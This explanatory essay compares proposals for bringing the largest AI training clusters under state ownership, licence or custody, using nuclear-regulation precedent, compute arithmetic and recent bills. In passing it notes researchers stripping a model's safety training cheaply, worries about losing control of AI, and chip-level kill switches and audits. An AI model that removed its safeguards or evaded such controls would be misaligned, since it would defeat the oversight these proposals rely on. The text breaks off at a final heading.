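# State ownership of only the largest AI training clusters

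## What the idea is and where it comes from

State ownership of the largest AI training clusters is a proposal for a government to take control of the few computing facilities large enough to train the most capable AI models. Everything smaller, including the ordinary trade in AI chips, would stay in private hands. The term "ownership" is used loosely, because only some versions give the state legal title to the facility or its chips. In others, a company keeps title but needs a licence that the government can withdraw, or the state or an international body takes custody, meaning that it controls who may enter the site and what may run there. Every version needs a cutoff for how large a facility must be before it falls under state control. The cutoff distinguishes the proposal from nationalising the AI industry, since universities, start-ups and most cloud customers would go on using chips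 much as they do now.

### Chips, clusters and the arithmetic of a training run

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, and these operations are most of the work of running a modern AI model. A cluster is a set of these chips networked so that they can work on one job, and a frontier cluster is one large enough to train a model among the most capable of its time. Compute means the processing that chips do, or their capacity to do it.

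To train a model, chips run examples through it, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pre-training comes first and uses a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct, now often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular models answer millions of people, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took up most AI compute.

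The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. A total of FLOP measures how much work a training run takes. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. The two relate as distance and speed do:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s × utilisation)

Chips in a training cluster run below their theoretical top speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. The share of top speed they reach is called utilisation, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume 40% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, does 4 × 10^19 FLOP every second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times what Sastry and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, would take it 2.5 million seconds, or about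 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for the same run, and the resulting model would be obsolete long before it was ready.

### The nuclear model

The legal precedent for this kind of cutoff is the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it, on behalf of the United States, the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Section 4 exempted a facility only if it was useful for research and development in fields the Act listed, such as nuclear processes and medical uses, and its potential production rate was too low, "in the opinion of the Commission", for its operator to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

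In that clause, Congress did not specify a weight in kilograms, a monthly output or the length of the "reasonable period." It described what a private facility must not be able to do, and left the Commission to judge which facilities could do it. If engineers learned to build a bomb from less material, the Commission could tighten the limit without a new law. But an owner could not tell from the Act alone whether the state had to own a particular plant. Because the clause used the word "potential," a plant big enough to supply a weapon belonged to the state even if its operator meant to run it slowly or for peaceful ends.

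The test applies quite well to AI. The production rate becomes a cluster's FLOP/s at realistic utilisation, and the quantity of material in a bomb becomes the total FLOP needed to train a model that the government considers dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that this total is 10^26 FLOP and that a reasonable period is a year. The cutoff is then about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 8,000 H100s. If the period is 90 days, the cutoff rises to about 32,000 H100s. In this example, the choice of a "reasonable period", the vaguest phrase in the 1946 clause, changes the cutoff by a factor of four. Deciding which models are dangerous is much harder. Physicists in 1946 knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb took, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and that amount falls as training methods improve.

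The 1946 regime was also stricter than the AI proposal. A facility had to meet both conditions to escape state ownership, so a plant with no research use belonged to the Commission however small its output. Congress also gave the Commission title to all fissionable material, including what exempt laboratories made, with compensation for lawful private producers. Anyone who wanted to transfer uranium or thorium after it was mined needed a licence, unless the Commission considered the quantity unimportant. A faithful copy for AI would arguably include state title to trained models and licences for chip sales, but the proposal to control only the largest clusters includes neither. The 1946 law was less strict than its reputation suggests in one respect, because it let the Commission hire private contractors to produce material in government-owned plants if they filed reports, accepted frequent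 inspection and followed its safety and security rules.

Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* then allowed private ownership under licence. The clause in the U.S. Code (2010) still exempts small research facilities, and now also exempts facilities "licensed by the Commission". The United States kept title to the nuclear material that licensed facilities used or produced until Congress removed that rule in 1964, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code.

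### Why large clusters

AI could be governed through roughly four of its inputs: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. In a February 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes argued that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no authority can recall them. Civil liberties limit how far anyone can control skilled people, whose talent is also hard to measure. Compute comes from chips, which inspectors can count and whose specifications are published. Only one user at a time can use a given chip's capacity. Very few companies make these chips. According to the paper, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced ones in 2020, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

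Large clusters are also more visible. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a big data centre costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a grid connection. Only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, reported on its page *AI data centers* in September 2026 that the power record for a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. However, a satellite image shows a large data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres do not host AI clusters.

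This argument matters only if compute strongly affects what models can do. The paper's evidence is the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and developers paid for that growth because it kept producing better models.

Training is also easier to regulate than later use, because a frontier model is trained once, in a place that is hard to hide. A copy of the finished model runs on modest hardware, and if thieves steal the model or its developer publishes the weights, a regulator would have to find every machine that runs a copy.

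Finally, a policy limited to large clusters would affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They recommended that governments exempt small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy and partly to limit the concentration of power. This recommendation is the closest their paper comes to the principle of owning only the largest clusters.

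It falls short of an argument for state ownership. The authors say they are not prescribing specific policies, and their reasons support more than one remedy. If clusters are easy to see and measure, a government can require their owners to report them or hold a licence, without owning anything itself. If a handful of firms make the chips, that is a reason to regulate the chip trade. The power to exclude bears most directly on ownership and custody, because whoever physically holds the chips can, in the last resort, unplug them. A state that wants to hold that power directly, rather than rely on court orders, has a reason to want possession of the building.

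The paper acknowledges that controlling compute has limits. A small private cluster could produce a narrow but dangerous biological model, since AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with under 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models took. Researchers used $200 and one chip to strip the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. And as methods improve, each level of capability takes less compute to reach. The paper still expects the most capable models of any given year to need the largest clusters, as long as more compute keeps improving results and training across many scattered sites stays impractical. In that case, a government that controls the largest clusters decides when a new capability first appears and who has it first. It cannot stop the capability from spreading eventually, so the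 paper suggests using the time gained to build defences.

### How far the comparison with uranium goes

Sastry and colleagues draw the nuclear comparison themselves, in an appendix. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips yields a model of lower or higher capability. Both chains are slow and expensive, and inspectors can monitor both at a few points. Nuclear inspectors watch enrichment capacity especially closely because it sets the "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to make enough material for one weapon. Breakout time is the same quantity as the reasonable period in the 1946 Act, and its equivalent for a cluster is the 29 days in the example above. Sastry and colleagues see an encouraging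 precedent in the later system of record-keeping, export controls and international inspection, which managed the risk without any one government owning the world's enrichment plants.

They also list where the comparison fails. A chip does the processing, so it resembles a centrifuge more than uranium. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with a radiation detector. The most serious difference is that a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains its leaked weights can skip the expensive training, whereas someone who learns how a bomb works still needs material that is hard to make. A government could own and physically secure every frontier cluster in the country and still lose the models over a network. Owning the clusters therefore achieves little unless the state also secures the weights.

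### From public to private hands

When Congress wrote the 1946 clause, the government already owned the production plants, which had been built for the wartime Manhattan Project. The largest AI machines were once government property too. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The first leader was Summit, at the U.S. Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. China's Sunway OceanLight led in 2021, and Oak Ridge regained the lead with Frontier in 2022, before companies overtook the laboratories. The performance and cost figures below come from the dataset, and the last column applies the formula given earlier.

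| Date | Leading machine | Owner | Top speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.5 × 10^18 | $200 million | 2.3 years |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 1.4 × 10^19 | $600 million | 200 days |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.4 × 10^19 | $900 million | 120 days |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 2.0 × 10^20 | $7 billion | 15 days |

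Across the whole dataset, the privately owned share of performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership or substantial state funding make up the rest. The best public machine in early 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The performance of the leading private systems had been growing 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the leading public system's performance as a fraction of the leading private system's falls by about 30% a year.

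The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the shift toward private ownership is a much safer conclusion. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is probably mostly private and the data probably understate the shift. Pilz and colleagues explain the shift as a cycle in which, once AI models had commercial value, investment paid for bigger clusters, which produced better models and drew in more investment. Public laboratories, with slow-growing budgets and a few machines meant for science, had no such cycle. Pilz and colleagues add that governments also know less about the frontier than they used to, because companies disclose less about their research and infrastructure.

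Later figures use a different measure but show ownership becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This counts chips wherever they are, so it does not show how many are in clusters large enough to matter here. The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI has found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, which suits a proposal meant to leave most computing alone. In September 2026 it launched a separate tracker, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), to estimate how much compute the big developers use.

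According to an entry in Epoch AI's database, Oracle would lease a cluster planned at Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A government that wanted to own that cluster would first have to work out whom to buy it from.

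## The proposals on record and what each would put in state hands

Since 2023, investors, researchers, advisory bodies and members of Congress have made at least a dozen proposals for bringing frontier AI training under public control. None of the twelve compared here would give the state ownership of only the largest clusters. The AI strategist Charles Jennings's proposal comes closest. Seven others would reach a similar result without a general transfer of ownership, by having a government or an international body run one exclusive facility, license private ones, or supervise chips. Three more propose an American national project, which would put the frontier under public control only if the leading companies took part. The twelfth is a Senate bill that would order officials to draw up options, including nationalisation.

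Other writers and politicians want the state to buy AI companies or shares in them, and the press tends to call all of this nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* replaces that word with narrower questions about who has custody of a frontier system, who controls access to it, who may release it and who makes the final decision.

### Jennings and the Atomic Energy Commission model

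Jennings argued in a 2023 Politico essay that the United States needed "to nationalize key parts of AI" and proposed a new "Humane AI Commission", according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. His proposal is close to state ownership of only the largest clusters, because "key parts" implies that most of the industry would stay private. But the phrase could cover clusters, model weights or research teams, and a government that took only the clusters would still have to decide how large a cluster must be to count as key.

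James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, attacked a plan of this type the same year in The Hill, in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He did not name the plan's author. As he described it, the federal government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it, much as contractors ran the Atomic Energy Commission's plants after 1946. Erwin objects that the Commission served the public badly. He says it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and by the 1970s had such a poor environmental record that the government scrapped it.

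His evidence bears on state ownership less than he suggests. The Commission made bombs, promoted civilian reactors and regulated them, and the bomb tests followed from its weapons work. Congress also let private firms own reactors under licence from 1954, so most of the Commission's history is not evidence about exclusive state ownership. Erwin's second case is ARPANET, the Defense Department's early computer network. Work began in 1966, and a common language for linking networks was adopted in 1983. He blames government control for the 17-year delay, although the Defense Department also paid for the development of that language. His stronger argument is that an agency with several missions will favour the one its government cares about most. If a state owned the frontier clusters, its armed forces would presumably be among the first to get access.

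### One facility for the whole world

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, described a thought experiment called the Island in his Financial Times article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). Experts who wanted to build AI far more capable than humans would have to work in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results off the island only once the experts had proved them safe. Hogarth modelled the idea on Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which member governments fund and run jointly. A commentary that Today in the Markets reposted praised the idea for removing the race between profit-driven companies, but its writer found it hard to imagine governments creating such an agency quickly. Hogarth's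 restriction depends on what developers intend to build. That works for a thought experiment, but an inspector could not apply it to a cluster because a developer can deny the intention.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium of states that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would work in a single facility isolated from the internet, possibly in Singapore, and its scientists would undergo background checks and monitoring. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP).

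That figure was low even in 2023. It is about a twentieth of the estimated compute behind GPT-4, and by the previous section's arithmetic, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach it in 29 days. The threshold applies to the total compute used in a training run, regardless of the facility. The consortium would therefore get its monopoly from a ban on larger runs elsewhere. Existing clusters would stay with their owners, who could still use them for smaller runs and for narrow systems such as fraud detection or the reading of medical images. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues sketch a two-level version, in which national regulators would audit runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

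Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. Member states would require them to block oversized runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring because providers already track how much their customers use. That argument doesn't cover developers that own their clusters. xAI, for example, owned Colossus and trained its own models, so there was no independent provider to track its use or block a run. The longer-term measures that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, a chip directory and export controls on chips, designs and manufacturing equipment, would partly close this gap. They also accept that better algorithms will let developers do more with less compute, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would bring more private clusters within reach of the ban.

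Unlike an ordinary national laboratory, the consortium would start from models of roughly GPT-4's ability, look for designs whose behaviour people can understand and limit, and make them more capable only after proving them safe. The authors concede that putting all such work in one place could slow it down. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be less secure. They don't address whether governments would agree to this, but they think national bans in the United States and a few other countries could come first and grow into a treaty.

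*Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on the compute that anyone else may use. A public laboratory that works slowly will fall behind private rivals unless they are restricted, so the cap would give the consortium time to study how to control powerful systems without having to race. The consortium would also help enforce its own monopoly by preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

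Miotti and three co-authors expanded this into *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan called for a 20-year ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and for national licensing of frontier developers and large data centres. An international commission would then set compute limits, and a joint laboratory called GUARD would do the most advanced work still allowed. Private companies could keep their data centres, but a regulator could withdraw the licence to run one.

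### An American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came to public control from the opposite motive. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the U.S. government would take charge of the race to superintelligence before the end of the decade, mainly to beat China and stop Chinese spies from stealing the models. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would quickly build enormous clusters. He thought the government might work with companies as the Pentagon does with its main weapons contractors, or form a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies, but he did not expect it to seize companies outright. The companies could then keep title to everything while security officials decided who entered the building and what left it. He offered this mostly as a forecast, though he also defended it as the least bad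 outcome.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and assign its highest priority rating to the goods they need, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Unlike the wartime project, this programme would leave the clusters in the companies' hands and pay them to build faster.

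In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, concentrated on the practical problems of spying, sabotage and loss of control over the AI itself. They warned that builders may be unable to add enough security to an existing data centre. This matters more to a government that plans to acquire clusters than anything in the Commission's recommendation, because some of the largest private sites might not be worth buying.

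None of the three plans includes a size cutoff. A project defined by its goal takes in whatever facilities it needs, and a company that stays out of the project can keep its own frontier cluster unless Congress passes a separate ban. A national project could therefore meet its goal while several frontier clusters in the United States remain outside state control.

### Licences and monitored sites

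Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a system of licences and caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wanted governments to agree a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on training any one model and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of running it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days of training to reach the first limit, and its theoretical top speed equals the second. Below the caps, developers of the more powerful systems would need a licence to train and release them, with stricter terms as a system combines more autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also favoured building controls into the chips so that the chips could stop working unless a regulator renewed their permission. A regulator could then shut down a cluster without owning it or sending anyone to the site.

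Most of these proposals cover only training, on the view that whoever controls training decides which models exist. Aguirre's second cap is unusual because it limits running speed. It reflects a worry that a finished model could become dangerous just by running very fast, and it would need enforcement even in data centres that do no training.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, proposed the most extensive controls on hardware. Their draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. This amounts to a form of custody, because owners could keep their chips but could not use them unobserved or choose where to house them.

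Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit. The one-year example in the previous section came to 8,000 H100s, 500 times as many. Such a low threshold leaves a safety margin in case algorithms improve or owners secretly pool several small clusters. It is also inconsistent with the principle of leaving ordinary computing alone, because university departments and small start-ups would have to move their machines.

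### What Congress has in front of it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the bill before the U.S. Congress that mentions nationalisation by name. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. One of the programme's eight activities would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". The position of that last condition makes it unclear whether officials should draft the options now or wait until superintelligence looks close. The bill also does not define nationalisation, so the options could concern companies, models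 or clusters.

The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days and to update it every year. The plan would include licensing requirements, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and ways to keep the rules effective as algorithms improve. The bill does not list nationalisation among the plan's contents, though it does call for "clearly articulated options" for scenarios of imminent concern, which could include it. The Department would therefore have to work on nationalisation, but the bill does not expressly require it to report its conclusions in the plan.

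In the meantime, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not transfer title to any cluster. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a covered system while they refused. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. A government that used this power would have copies of the most capable models in the country. In one respect, this would give it more than owning the buildings would, since a thief would target the weights. The bill's threshold is also much more rigid than the flexible 1946 test. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

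A year later, in September 2026, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a column hostile to the bill, it would stop all training and modification of systems that took 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that companies would then need permits for "advanced" AI, a term whose definition the head of the new department could adjust as the technology changed. The head would also have complete access to the companies' data centres.

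This is a licence with custody-like rights of entry, but it could also give the state title indirectly. According to Heffernan, companies that broke the rules would lose their federal charter and could forfeit their intellectual property and assets. Those assets would presumably include any cluster the company owned, but a company that rented its chips would have no cluster to forfeit.

Sanders's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026, has a physical size cutoff, which most of the proposals lack. It would stop the construction or upgrading of data centres above 20 megawatts that have dense server racks or liquid cooling, and of sites that develop or run AI models at scale. By the power figures in the previous section, 20 megawatts supplies at most 16,000 H100s. The ban would apply regardless of who owned the site, so it would also stop the government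 from building its own frontier cluster.

The November 2026 midterm elections changed these bills' prospects by giving Democrats both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and report that the party has not settled its AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump prefers voluntary measures, such as the safety audit accord that he and six technology executives signed in September, and dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Democrats would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and many more to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so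 its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The twelve proposals compared

| Proposal | What public hands would hold | Where the line falls | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings (2023) | "Key parts" of AI, with a public commission | No compute figure | The rest of the industry |
| Hogarth's Island (2023) | One secure international facility | Attempts to build "God-like" AI | Other AI work |
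| Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | One consortium with the sole right to train advanced models | 10^24 FLOP per run | Existing clusters, for smaller runs |
| *Taking control* (2023) | The same consortium, with a global compute cap | The cap | Work below the cap |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Power to license, and a joint laboratory | Tiers of compute limits | Licensed and smaller facilities |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Direction and security of a national project | No cutoff | Probably title |
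| U.S.-China Commission (2024) | Contracts and priority orders | No cutoff | Companies and their clusters |
| Gladstone (2025) | A secure national project | No cutoff | Work outside the project |
| Aguirre (2025) | Power to license, and hard caps | 10^27 FLOP to train, 10^20 FLOP/s to run | Title to chips and sites |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Access to models, and a set of options | More than 10^26 operations | All clusters |
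| MIRI draft (2025) | Monitoring of the sites that house chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Title, and very small sets of chips |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Permits and entry to data centres, with forfeiture for breach | 10^25 operations for the pause | Title, unless the owner breaks the rules |

The numerical limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and nearly all of them apply to a training run or a finished model. Only the MIRI draft limits how much computing capacity can be housed together without official monitoring. A government that wants to own clusters would have difficulty applying the other limits, because it has to decide whether to take a cluster before anyone has used it, when there is no FLOP total to measure.

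### Shares in companies

Some of the political interest in 2026 has been in government ownership of shares in AI companies. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported the Trump administration's interest in June. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its equity (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). It has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund through which citizens would share in the growth from AI. Senator Sanders has argued for a 50% public stake.

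A share is a claim on a company's profits and, if it carries votes, a say in choosing its directors. It does not give the holder title to any particular building or chip, or the right to enter the company's buildings. A government with 5% of the votes would lose any vote in which the other shareholders opposed it. With a majority, it could choose the board and, through the board, decide how the company uses its clusters. But it would then also control the offices, the consumer products and the thousands of ordinary chips that a policy limited to large clusters is meant to exclude.

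Kalash favours the weakest form, a small non-voting stake in companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy support. The returns would go into a separate fund that could pay for worker retraining, public compute or a citizens' dividend like the one Alaska pays from its oil wealth. He thinks companies might welcome this because it would make them look less like private interests that only take from the public. Of the uses he lists, only public compute would lead to state-owned machines, and the private frontier clusters would operate as they do now.

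In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the whole approach. It warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airline routes and fares until the late 1970s, when its chairman, Alfred Kahn, concluded that capture was so deep that the only remedy was to abolish the board. The comparison seems stronger against a large shareholding than against ownership of a few clusters. A government with half the shares in an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators restrained that company. If it owned only the machines, it could still profit from them but would have less reason to protect the developer's share price.

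Others want the state to take over the companies outright. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose doing so only if the companies fail financially. They want models that follow democratic values instead of corporate profit. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published at the end of October 2026, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want a few very rich men to control it. Neither proposal is about clusters, and buying a developer may not give the state one. If the government bought all of OpenAI, it would still have to rent the chips at Abilene from another company.

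## Choosing between ownership, licence and custody

A government that controls a cluster may be able to exclude users, inspect the site, stop a training run, choose what the machines train, move or sell the chips, and keep the resulting model. It can hold some of these powers without the rest. The table shows which powers come with each form of control. It assumes that title covers both the building and the chips, and that the state has not leased either to a company.

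| Power | Title | Licence | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude users | Yes | Only through licence conditions, or by withdrawing the licence | Yes, at the door and on the network |
| Inspect | Yes | If the law or the licence provides for it | Yes, continuously |
| Stop a run | Yes, through whoever operates the site | By an order that the company must carry out | Yes, directly |
| Choose what is trained | Yes, if the state also pays for the work | No, only forbid | No, only forbid |
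| Move or sell the chips | Yes | No, but it can restrict sales | It can block removal but cannot sell |
| Keep the resulting model | Only if a contract provides for it | No | It can hold a copy, without owning it |

The column for title is the least reliable, because an owner can give up its powers by contract. If the state bought a cluster and leased it back to the company for five years, it might have less control over the machines during the lease than a regulator with a well-drafted licence would.

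### The national laboratory model

The United States has long owned some laboratories without running them. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a company, university or non-profit supplies the managers and staff. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to run what is now Los Alamos. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories now work this way. The government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, as the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains.

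*Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* requires the University of California to manage, operate and staff Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and to carry out the research that the Department assigns. The university chooses its own methods, and the Department grades the results each year. The university can earn a performance fee of up to $10.9 million in the year to September 2026, about 0.9% of the estimated cost base of $1.23 billion.

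Liability is less clear. The government takes on the long-term liability for the infrastructure, according to *Government-owned, contractor-operated* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. That would cover a worn-out cooling plant, but it doesn't settle who pays if a model trained at the site helps someone attack a hospital's computers. An operator earning $11 million a year could lose decades of fees in one large judgment, so it would probably ask the government to cover such claims. If the government agreed, the operator would have one less reason to be careful.

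Under this arrangement, the state would own a frontier cluster's building and chips, and an AI company would become the contractor. The company's engineers would stay on its payroll and keep running the training software, but they would work on what the government assigned. The company would seem to have little reason to accept this at Berkeley's rates. The hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $1.75 billion a year over four years, and a 0.9% fee on that would be about $16 million a year. A company that expects to earn billions from a model would want much more, so the government would probably have to let it train commercial models on the state's machines or keep the results. Either concession would give up a power the state had bought the cluster to gain.

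### One disputed run under each form

Suppose a company wants to start a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which would take 29 days. Officials object because they think the finished model could break into well-defended computer networks.

Under a licence, much depends on whether the company needs approval before each run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a system of approval for each run could develop. Companies would at first only have to notify the government of a planned run, later also submit a structured case that it was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval. To find undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to random chips, because a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a secret run.

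With pre-approval, officials can stop a disputed training run by withholding approval, and the company has to prove its case. Without pre-approval, officials must find a breach of the licence, issue an order and go to court if the company refuses. Belfield would also let only compliant companies accumulate advanced chips. This restriction is a serious threat to a company planning its next cluster, but a much weaker one if the company already has the chips it needs.

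The United States has no general licence of this kind. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported in October that no single, comprehensive federal law governs AI development. But a licence requirement can take effect quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, and they stayed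 offline for 18 days.

Ninety minutes is about 0.2% of a 29-day run. However, the June order is weaker evidence about training than its speed suggests, because it restricted who could use two finished models. If the same order were applied to a cluster, foreign engineers would have to leave the run, but American engineers could still finish it. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a model counts as an export.

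The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the House, would explicitly empower the Department of Homeland Security to order an AI system slowed or shut down after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it would not cover the disputed run, because a model still in training has earned nothing. Even if it did, the maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $580 million over 29 days, which a company might pay for a sufficiently valuable model. Casar and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would be harder to treat as a business expense, since Wilkins reports that it includes 20-year prison sentences for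 the worst offenders.

Under custody, by contrast, the officer in charge of the site could stop a run without the company's cooperation. Guards could turn the staff away, or a technician could cut the power, and the run would stop within minutes. The custody agreement would determine what officials have to prove beforehand. It might let the officer halt any run pending a review, or only after a panel has found a danger. An international custodian could be much slower if its member states had to vote. The company could still sue, but the machines would probably stand idle while the court considered the case.

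If the state owns the cluster and assigns the work, the responsible department can decline to assign a run without having to prove anything about the model. Stopping a run already in progress is harder, because the operators work for the contractor. The department would have to send them an instruction and rely on them to follow it, much as a regulator would. An owner that wants to be able to stop a run within minutes therefore needs its own staff on site. If the state had promised a company time on the machines, it might also have to pay damages for breaking that promise.

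### Whether control requires ownership

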